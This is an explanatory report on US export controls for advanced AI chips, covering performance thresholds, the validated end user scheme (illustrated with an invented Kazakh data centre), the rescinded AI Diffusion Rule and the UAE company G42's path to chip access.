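# Trust-based access to advanced AI chips and models for foreign developers

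## What is controlled, and what it means to grant access on trust

Advanced AI chips are processors built to carry out many multiplications and additions at once. Developers use them to train and run AI models. The United States restricts their export, and a foreign company that wants them often needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on chips. BIS can review each shipment separately, or it can grant trust-based access, which is permission based on things like who the company is, how it has behaved and what it has promised to do. Access to models has also become an issue. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the US developer Anthropic.

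### Why a few thousand chips matter

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. For a large model, this could plausibly take 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 160 years to finish the training run. Four thousand of them would take two weeks in theory and perhaps five in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

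The chips also have to exchange results constantly. NVIDIA lists its own link between H100s at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for the standard PCIe connection. A thousand chips scattered over a hundred offices are therefore much less useful to a developer than a thousand in one building, which helps explain why the US rules cover servers and whole data centres as well as individual chips.

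Running a finished model takes fewer chips than training one, but still many. A model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading one copy takes thirteen of them, and a service with millions of users needs many copies. The generation of chip matters too. In April 2026 benchmark results cited by NVIDIA, generating a million tokens (fragments of words) with one open model cost about $0.09 on the H100 and about $0.02 on the newer B200. The two tests used different software, so the chip may not account for the whole gap.

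### What the controls are for

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems, high-tech surveillance and China's military modernisation. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026, adds cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and disinformation to these concerns.

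Competition with China is the other motive. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a US effort to keep its lead in chips and AI and slow China's progress, partly because Chinese policy tries to turn commercial advances to military use. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" in AI. But one member of Congress passed on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a constituent's warning that broad controls would damage US industry and leave a gap for foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, to fill. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep them as focused as possible.

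The two motives lead to different ideas of what a trustworthy customer is. A foreign company that keeps its promises about military use has done what Washington wants if the worry is weapons, but it can still be a problem if the worry is losing the American lead, because its commercial models make a rival stronger.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). BIS cites it as Executive Order 14434 and now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for what it used to call AI. The "SI semiconductors" in its November rule are the same AI chips as before, and "SI" does not refer to "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a hypothetical machine intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some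 agencies were still using "AI" in December.

### How a US control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any one of these facts can mean the exporter needs a licence.

Each controlled item has a classification number. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them, such as AI servers, fall under 4A090. Some products have a different number because they also encrypt data, but paragraphs ending in ".z" apply the same controls to them if they match the performance of a 3A090 chip.

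Performance here mostly means total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2023 as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) the chip can do per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting TPP is used.

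NVIDIA's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion eight-bit operations per second for the SXM version of the H100, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* reference table explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero, and that the value without it is half. The EAR count only the figure without sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. The TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The sixteen-bit figures give the same result, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

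3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, though BIS counts only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without the density test, a manufacturer could sell several small chips to do the work of one large one. A lower band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP reaches 4,800. These thresholds come from the 2023 text.

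BIS uses the same measure elsewhere. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case review of some sales to China and Macau. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the limits as a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is under both, though using the advertised figure with sparsity would give a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly put the chip over the limit. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for whole data centres, which 758 H100s just exceed. At full speed, that many chips would complete the training run imagined above in about eleven weeks.

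**The destination.** The EAR sort countries into groups. Countries in A:5 receive the most favourable treatment, while those in D:5, including China, are under a US arms embargo. D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that since 19 November 2026 advanced chips again need a licence for D:1, D:4 and D:5, and now also for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Diversion means that chips end up in a place or with a user that BIS did not authorise.

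Whether a chip needs a licence can depend on who will use it and for what. A company can face a licence requirement even outside its home country because of its ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, or because it is on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties that face special restrictions. Under an end-use rule, a chip that would otherwise need no licence requires one because of its planned use. The table shows how these rules combine for advanced chips and servers.

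| What the rule looks at | When the exporter needs a licence |
|---|---|
| Destination | The item is going to Country Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 (the 2023 text leaves out countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, a further list of partners), or to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| End user | The recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the item is going |
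| End use | The exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to such a company |
| Listed party | The recipient is on the Entity List |

In the EAR, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller who avoids asking obvious questions is not protected by its ignorance. This is the legal reason for know-your-customer checks, in which a seller or data centre finds out who its customers are, who owns them and what they want the computing power for.

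An exporter that needs a licence can sometimes proceed without applying for one, under a licence exception that sets conditions. Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, which BIS created in 2023, the exporter gives notice instead of applying. Where an application is necessary, the outcome depends largely on BIS's review policy. BIS normally approves applications reviewed under a presumption of approval and rejects those reviewed under a presumption of denial. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open and gives BIS the most room to bargain over conditions.

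### Chips made outside the United States

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. US law applies to a server shipped from there to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States, because the foreign direct product rule places certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment under the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of this provision for advanced chips. The provision can bind the factory as well as the seller. When BIS put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that foundries would need a BIS licence before sending them the chips they had ordered. After the first sale, the EAR also cover reexport from one foreign country to another and transfer within a country, so a Malaysian owner who sells a server to a neighbour may need US permission.

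Enforcing this abroad is harder than legislating it, since US officials cannot search a foreign warehouse on their own authority. They depend on governments that have controls of their own:

- Taiwan licenses exports of strategic high-tech goods and can check what its factories ship, and to whom.
- Singapore can inspect strategic goods that pass through its port and prosecute traders for false declarations.
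- Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance US AI chips.
- The European Union has a common list of dual-use goods, while the authorities of the member states issue the licences and check the stated end use.

These powers mostly cover goods and paperwork at a border, so they help little once the chips are in a data centre and the customer logs in from another country. Other governments also have a reason to use the powers they have, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in November that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US system.

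### Approving a shipment, a country or a company

The January 2026 policy for China, published in the Federal Register, is an example of reviewing sales individually. It caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires each sale to comply with the rules on end users and end uses. It also requires the recipient to run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The recipient runs these checks after delivery, for as long as the chips are in service. Even a licence for a single sale therefore relies partly on trusting the buyer, though less than trust-based access does.

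Approving countries takes less work. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025, would have divided the world into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier (2026), another law firm, describes an exemption or a presumption of approval for the upper two. The weakness of this approach is that a careful operator and a smuggler's front company in the same country initially get the same treatment. To correct for this, the rule would have given better access to companies and destinations that accepted security conditions. After industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

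Under company approval, BIS investigates the recipient in advance and then allows shipments without deciding on each one, as it does for a validated end user. This suits data centre operators, which buy thousands of chips over several years and cannot plan around an uncertain decision on every delivery. It also gives BIS some leverage, because a company that breaks its commitments can lose its future supply. But the approval is based on what BIS found when it investigated. The company's owners, managers and customers change over time, and BIS learns of a change only if someone reports it or an inspector finds it.

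Access can also depend almost entirely on a company's identity, with very little examination of its conduct. The licence requirement for the five diversion-risk countries does not apply to companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that the exporter meets reporting requirements. If an American-owned and a Malaysian-owned data centre on the same street in Malaysia ordered identical servers, only the Malaysian-owned one would need a licence under that rule. The exemption makes some sense because a US parent has assets and executives within reach of American courts, but US ownership is not evidence that an operator knows its customers any better.

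### How trust can fail

The most familiar failure is diversion, in which the approved company, or someone along the supply chain, passes the chips to a forbidden user or ships them to a forbidden place. Diversion leaves physical traces, such as an empty rack, a serial number that turns up in the wrong country, or an invoice to a nonexistent buyer. An inspector who enters the building and counts the chips has a fair chance of discovering it.

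Counting chips cannot detect remote access, in which a forbidden customer rents computing power over a network while every chip stays in its rack. For years the law largely did not cover this either. BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent a Chinese company the use of chips that nobody could have shipped to China without a licence. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap but does not close it, because it applies only above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. To find a breach, an inspector needs customer contracts, payment records and ownership registers, and has to identify who is behind any shell company that signed the lease.

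Misuse is harder still to detect. In this case, the chips are where they should be and the approved company is using them itself, but for a harmful or forbidden purpose such as unauthorised military work. The same hardware can train a shopping assistant or a model for planning cyberattacks, so evidence of misuse has to come from the workload, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret. NVIDIA advertises a "confidential computing" feature on the H100 that isolates an entire workload and protects its data and programs while they are in use. A hospital or a bank may need this protection, but an outside party checking a promise about use may then have little evidence beyond how many chips ran and for how long. By those measures, a large training run for a civilian model can look much the same as one for an army.

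## A certification scheme for foreign data centres

BIS vets recipients in advance under its validated end user programme, which it opened to data centres on 2 October 2024. Until then the programme had covered only China and India, and many of the listed companies made chips or chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made data centres eligible in every country where advanced chips needed a licence, apart from those in D:5. At the time, the eligible countries were mostly in the Middle East and Central Asia, with a few elsewhere, such as Vietnam.

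Steppe Compute, a company invented to illustrate the procedure, wants 4,000 H100s for a new building outside Almaty. Kazakhstan is in D:1, so Steppe's suppliers need a licence to send the chips unless Steppe has validated status. Steppe plans to rent the chips to two banks, a university and a Chinese-owned mining company. A Hong Kong fund owns 8% of its shares, and its existing network runs on switches from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

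### What Steppe has to disclose

Steppe applies by requesting an advisory opinion, the procedure companies use to ask BIS how it interprets its rules. A supplier could also apply on Steppe's behalf. The request lists each item by classification number and can cover any controlled equipment the data centre needs, including servers and network hardware. BIS excludes military goods (the "600 series") and anything it controls for reasons of missile technology or crime control.

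The questions are in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. They begin with every name the company trades under, the address of each site, its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments or armed forces. A post office box does not count as an address. These questions help catch front companies, which smugglers set up to place orders and which rarely have a building or a business history. Ownership also matters for remote access and misuse, because a Chinese parent company could use the chips without signing a rental contract. Steppe has to disclose its Hong Kong shareholder here. The 2024 text sets no percentage above which foreign ownership disqualifies an applicant, so the reviewers would have to decide whether the fund's 8% stake gives it any real influence.

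BIS also asks about business with organisations on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, its register of companies with links to certain foreign armed forces. The introduction to the 2024 rule adds several sanctions lists kept by the US Treasury and the State Department. However, BIS does not ask a general question about ties to D:5 countries, so an unlisted Chinese business partner might not appear in the application unless it is also an owner, a customer or a supplier.

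The question about supply chains does mention China by name. The applicant needs a plan that keeps Chinese equipment out of the data centre and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain, so Steppe would have to replace its Huawei switches. Switches carry the traffic between servers, and a manufacturer with a hidden way into them could copy data or let an outsider in.

To deal with remote access, BIS asks applicants for a list of current and potential customers, unless a law forbids them to share it. Steppe would name the mining company, and the reviewers could look up its parent. The list is less useful against a customer that hides behind a shell company, and the potential customers on it are only a forecast.

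The applicant must also explain why it needs the items and how much computing power each use will take. An order far larger than the expected demand could mean that the buyer intends to resell some of the chips. If Steppe estimates that the university needs 100 chips for weather research and it later uses 1,500, BIS has good reason to ask what the university is doing with them. These estimates are among the few parts of the application that could expose misuse, although they would not distinguish a weather model from a weapons simulation of the same size.

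### Security on paper

Steppe has to describe the physical security of every site, such as guards and round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules on which employees may enter the building or log in to its systems. Guards and locks protect mainly against diversion by theft. The digital measures cover remote users of the chips. A cloud provider must explain how it identifies its tenants, controls what they can reach, and logs and monitors activity. Without good logs, an investigator who learned that the mining company had shared its password could not work out what the other person did.

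The same part of the application covers staff vetting, security incident response, network layout and service providers. Steppe also describes its training programme and compliance procedures for export controls.

The 2024 scheme sets very few minimum requirements for any of this. BIS refers to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that publishes widely used security guidance. Otherwise, the applicant describes its own measures and the government judges whether they are good enough. This lets a small data centre propose measures that suit it, but Steppe cannot know before it applies whether a given lock, camera system or background check will pass.

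Someone with the authority to bind the company then signs a statement that it will follow the rules, keep the required records and admit US officials for on-site reviews. This makes it much harder for Steppe to say later that it misunderstood the terms.

### The Kazakh government and the US committee

To complete the process, Steppe needs its government to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. US officials could not inspect the site without the government's consent, and Steppe could not promise on its own that the state would never seize the chips or demand computing time for a ministry. The assurances are therefore relevant to all three failures, but their value depends on how much Washington trusts the government giving them.

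The End-User Review Committee decides on the application. According to BIS, the Department of Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. Under its standing procedures, the committee must approve a candidate unanimously but can remove one by majority vote. A single department that distrusts Steppe's shareholder could therefore block the application.

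The committee looks at the company's compliance record, its technology plans, its relationships with US and foreign companies and its ability to prevent diversion and misuse. It may want to visit the site first. It also considers Kazakhstan's export controls and whether the country supports the multilateral export control regimes, since a careful operator in a country with weak border controls is still a diversion risk.

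If the committee agrees, BIS sends a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions. BIS's examples of conditions include a ban on access for anyone working for a company on the Entity List and a limit on the computing power that customers of concern may use. For Steppe, the obvious condition would be a limit on what it rents to the mining company. If the committee refuses, Steppe's suppliers can still apply for ordinary licences, and the refusal creates no new licence requirement.

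### After approval

Before the first shipment, the seller must obtain a certificate from Steppe about the end use and its compliance with the scheme. The seller also gives Steppe written notice of what it ships under the authorisation. BIS can then compare the seller's records with Steppe's. If the seller's records show 4,000 chips and Steppe's show 3,600, the seller or Steppe has to explain the difference.

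Steppe may use the chips only at its own approved sites. It can move them between those sites within Kazakhstan, but it needs separate permission to send them abroad, and it cannot transfer them to another company under the scheme. The older programme for China and India does allow transfers within a country to a validated end user.

Twice a year, by 15 July and 15 January, Steppe reports to BIS on:

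- the eligible items it currently holds
- when the items arrived and who received them
- how it is using the computing power
- its current customers and what each one does with it

Between reports, Steppe must promptly disclose any important change. If the Hong Kong fund raised its stake from 8% to 40% in February, Steppe could not wait until its July report to disclose this. BIS can ask for the records at any time, inspect them on site, and suspend or revoke the authorisation.

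An inspector can check the inventory by counting chips, so this part of the scheme is fairly strong against diversion. The information on customers and their work is a weaker safeguard because Steppe writes it. In 2024, BIS did not require an independent auditor or say how often its own officials would visit. It has a limited number of officials, so a dishonest operator might reasonably expect years to pass between inspections.

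Another gap is that the conditions Steppe accepted for an item, including any promise about customers, lapse if BIS later drops the licence requirement for that item in Kazakhstan. Steppe would still be liable for earlier violations.

### Whether any data centre was approved

BIS expected ten applications and estimated that each would take 29.4 minutes to prepare, the standard figure for licence submissions. That seems too short for an application that includes a cybersecurity plan and a list of every customer.

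No data centre is publicly known to have received the status. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) describes the intended recipients as companies with very robust export and security controls, which limits who could qualify. Applications opened in October, while BIS was still working on further rules and guidance, and the scheme changed only fifteen weeks later. Big projects have gone ahead without the status. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Microsoft obtained an export licence to send Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, and that its president, Brad Smith, linked the approval to work on cybersecurity and physical security. Operators may therefore have to meet similar demands even if they never apply for validated status.

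### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS tried to extend this kind of trust to the whole world with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which started from a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 partners, among them Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier included Macau and the D:5 countries, and the middle tier covered the rest of the world.

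BIS split the data centre scheme into two types of status. Universal validated end users, which had headquarters in top-tier countries, could build data centres in many countries under one authorisation. National validated end users needed approval for each country, and companies from the middle tier could apply for this status. A middle-tier applicant also needed an arrangement between its government and Washington, and could lose its status if either government cancelled the arrangement. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a filing notice for exporters, gives each type its own code in the US export filing system and excludes D:5 countries and Macau from both.

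The rule then limited how many chips could go to the middle tier, measured in TPP. The figures are easier to picture in H100s:

| Recipient in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer placing small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All other uncertified buyers in one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One national validated end user in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

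Steppe's 4,000 chips total about 63 million TPP, which is too much to count as a small order. Without certification, they would use 8% of Kazakhstan's three-year allocation. As a national validated end user, Steppe would not draw on that allocation. Certification therefore mattered far more than it did in 2024, when it mainly saved time on licences.

Universal validated end users faced percentage limits instead, which BIS set out in Supplement No. 10, the guidelines for certified data centres. A company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that tier. A US company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 at home and could place at most 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than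 70,000 in any one country there, such as Kazakhstan. It would need at least four such countries to use its full 25%.

The competition motive explains these percentages better than security concerns do. BIS wanted most of the world's AI computing power to stay in the United States and allied countries, and even a trustworthy company could upset that by building too much elsewhere. The percentages do little to prevent diversion, remote access or misuse, because a well-run data centre does not become less secure when its owner builds another one.

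### Stricter security standards

The rule also replaced much of the 2024 scheme's open-ended description with fixed requirements. Several rely on FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its "High" level is for the most sensitive unclassified data.

| Subject | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The applicant describes its own plan | FedRAMP High controls and some extra ones, with a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor |
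| Building | The applicant describes its physical security | No windows in core server areas; roving guards at all hours, or intrusion detection with a 15-minute response |
| Ownership | The applicant describes its owners | No control or influence from D:5 countries or Macau; the company reports nearly all stakes and debts held there |
| Equipment | No Chinese equipment or vendors | No dependence on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from D:5 or Macau companies, or on equipment that US telecoms regulators list as a security risk |
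| Chip records | Current inventory | Inventory for each facility, including chips lost, damaged, moved or resold |

Chips do fail, so an operator could divert some, remove them from its inventory and claim that they had broken. The requirement to record losses and failures separately would at least let BIS notice if one data centre was losing far more chips than others. The operator also had to plan the security of each shipment with the chip provider, report thefts within 30 days and dispose of old chips verifiably.

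Staff vetting also became much stricter. A data centre could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government or armed forces of a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List. Huawei is on that list, so Steppe would have to find a new network engineer if its current one had once worked for Huawei in Almaty. The rule reduces the risk of an insider helping a former employer, but it excludes many experienced people in countries where Huawei built much of the telephone network.

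The 2025 standards were narrower on equipment. The 2024 text has no exception for ordinary Chinese products such as power supplies or fans, and few data centres could promise to contain none. The 2025 wording concentrates on the parts that matter most for security.

BIS also required certified companies to get permission before training the most advanced models in countries outside the top tier, although they could run finished models there. A separate control covered the export of some model weights. A restriction on training is harder to check than a rule about a building's physical features, such as its windows, because it requires knowing what the chips are running.

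### Objections and withdrawal

Companies complained that the rule was complex and warned that buyers who reached their limit would turn to Chinese suppliers. The tiers also divided the European Union, placing 17 of its 27 members, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle tier even though goods move freely across the single market. This was awkward for governments that considered themselves close US allies but were trusted less than their neighbours.

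A reasonable argument for the caps is that they limit how many chips a forbidden user can obtain when vetting fails. But a cap applies equally to careful and careless companies, and it gives a company at its limit no further reward for improving its security. The rule only partly addressed these problems, by raising the cap for certified companies.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date, with the baseline security requirements to follow in January 2026. Two days before the May date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

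The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, checked in August 2026, still contains the security standards. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period which parts of the rule remained valid, since some had codified earlier BIS guidance. This was a bad time for an operator like Steppe to apply, because the 2025 amendments had replaced the 2024 version of the scheme and BIS had said it would not enforce the amendments.

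The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. It removed the worldwide licence requirement and other changes the rule had made, and noted that it had never enforced them.

The effect on the 2024 scheme is less clear. BIS created that scheme in a separate, earlier rule, and its summary of the November changes does not mention abolishing it. The most natural reading is that the Diffusion Rule's amendments disappear and the 2024 version returns. But the November rule also amends part 748 of the EAR, which contains the validated end user programme, so whether the scheme survives depends on the exact wording there. An operator should check the current § 748.15 before spending money on an application.

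If the 2024 wording is back, the scheme now covers more countries than it did originally, because it applies wherever advanced chips need a licence, except in D:5 countries. Since November that includes the five diversion-risk countries, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could apply for validated status and avoid a separate licence for each delivery.

### How BIS withdrew approval from chip factories

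The programme for China has a much longer record. BIS (2007) approved the first five companies there, with 14 sites between them, and set no expiry date. The approvals were narrow. By 2024, a Boeing joint venture in Tianjin could receive certain machine tools, but only if they were no more accurate than 13 microns. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, had different permissions for different sites in China.

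The programme became more important after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had large memory chip factories there and needed a steady supply of US tools and parts. BIS first gave them temporary permission, and in October 2023 it expanded their validated status so that they could keep receiving these supplies without individual licences. Intel's former factory in Dalian, which SK Hynix had agreed to buy, also had validated status.

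In December 2024, BIS removed three companies from the programme in the same rule that added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024) in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian factory would lose their status at the end of the year.

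BIS called the arrangement a loophole that put US companies at a disadvantage, because no US-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. It did not accuse the foreign companies of diverting equipment or breaking their promises. It said it intended to grant licences to keep the existing factories running, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. For 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences in place of their earlier approvals, which had no expiry date.

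This is a problem for a scheme that asks companies to invest in security in return for reliable supply. Steppe might replace its switches, turn away customers and admit inspectors, and still lose its status because a new administration wanted a different policy. The threat of withdrawal also works less well on a data centre than on a chip factory. A factory constantly needs new parts, so losing supply soon disrupts its work, while a data centre that already has all its chips can keep renting them out for years.

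## G42 and the United Arab Emirates

Steppe would have to answer a long questionnaire and agree to inspections before it could receive chips without individual licences. G42, a real AI company in Abu Dhabi, gained similar access in a different way. In 2023 its ties to China worried US intelligence officials. In July 2026 BIS let it buy Nvidia's most advanced chips without a licence, at least until April 2027.

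G42 builds data centres, sells cloud computing and invests in other companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The validated end user scheme treats the host government's assurances as a check on the company, but G42's chairman is a senior member of that government. This may make G42's promises more reliable, since few people in Abu Dhabi could overrule him, but it also leaves the US government without an independent guarantor if G42 breaks them.

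### Chinese ties

Much of what the public knows about G42's Chinese ties comes from press reports about US intelligence. *American National Security for Sale*, by Senate Banking Democrats, compiles many of them. It is a partisan attack on the Trump administration's dealings with the UAE, but its footnotes cite the original articles.

According to the Democrats, G42 built its infrastructure with Chinese companies such as Huawei and had close business ties with Beijing Genomics Institute, a genetics company. Huawei and the institute were both on US blacklists, and officials considered adding G42 itself to the Entity List. The Democrats also say that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, used to run a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as a spying tool of the Emirati government.

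The Democrats also write that US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. If this is true, G42 contributed to the kind of military use that worries BIS. But the *Financial Times* headline in their footnote refers to "UAE technology", so the American origin is uncertain. They give no date for the transfer, so it may have happened before G42 changed its policy towards China.

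That change came mostly in 2024. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes this as groundwork for an investment by Microsoft. G42 also removed Huawei equipment from its operations, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

Removing equipment is fairly good evidence, because it costs money and an engineer can inspect the result. The divestments are harder to judge. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. The Senate Democrats present this as a way to obscure G42's links to Beijing. The transfer took those holdings off G42's books, but if the same people had influence over both firms, their interests in China would have changed little.

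Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its Chinese ties. Nobody outside the government can assess that claim without seeing the due diligence.

### Microsoft as investor and auditor

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, while G42 moved some of its computing work to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft said the deal was backed by a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, which it called the first of its kind. TNW reports that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the Biden administration supported the partnership even as it tightened controls on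 chips.

This puts an American company, Microsoft, between the US government and G42. BIS cannot enter an Emirati data centre on its own authority, but Microsoft operates the cloud platform and can see at least some of the activity on it. Microsoft also has much more to lose in an American court than G42 does.

But Microsoft has a conflict of interest as an auditor, because it owns part of G42 and profits from the partnership. It would probably report a blatant violation, since hiding one could endanger its own export licences. Its commercial interests might affect its judgment in doubtful cases, such as a customer whose ownership is unclear. The value of the audits also depends heavily on how often Microsoft uses its audit rights and whether it has to give the findings to either government.

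Microsoft also needed export licences. *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, says the Biden administration reluctantly let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024. In return, the administration set strict security requirements, including that G42 cut ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers. Microsoft obtained another licence, for Nvidia chips, in 2025.

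A licence gives BIS more control than a private agreement does, because breaking the licence's conditions violates US export law and BIS can refuse the next shipment. BIS could use Microsoft's sales to pressure G42. CEPA doubts that BIS can enforce such terms well, and calls the agency understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of a much larger project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of data centre capacity, the largest outside the United States. G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies, under a new framework between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration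 Partnership.

The announcement contained two important safeguards. The governments would work together on stronger know-your-customer checks, and they reserved the computing power for US hyperscalers (the companies with the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Google) and approved cloud providers. The second safeguard depends on the quality of the approval process, since a small provider could pass the checks and then rent its share to someone who would have failed them.

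According to the Senate Democrats, Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 100,000 of them going to G42. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said that much about the Gulf deals was still unknown and that the administration might not yet have settled some crucial terms.

Deliveries were slow, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department held back approvals while it pressed the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. In November 2025 the department authorised up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. At the same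 number of chips per megawatt, the finished campus would hold about 1.75 million.

The November approval came with what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By July 2026 only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42. BIS therefore had less than eight months of experience with this approval when it dropped the licence requirement, and even less experience with G42 running the chips.

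### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42's compliance system for these chips is called the Regulated Technology Environment. In an announcement carried by AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 says this technology and compliance framework governs the chips' deployment and is approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says that certain UAE companies built frameworks to meet US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, but it does not name G42's system.

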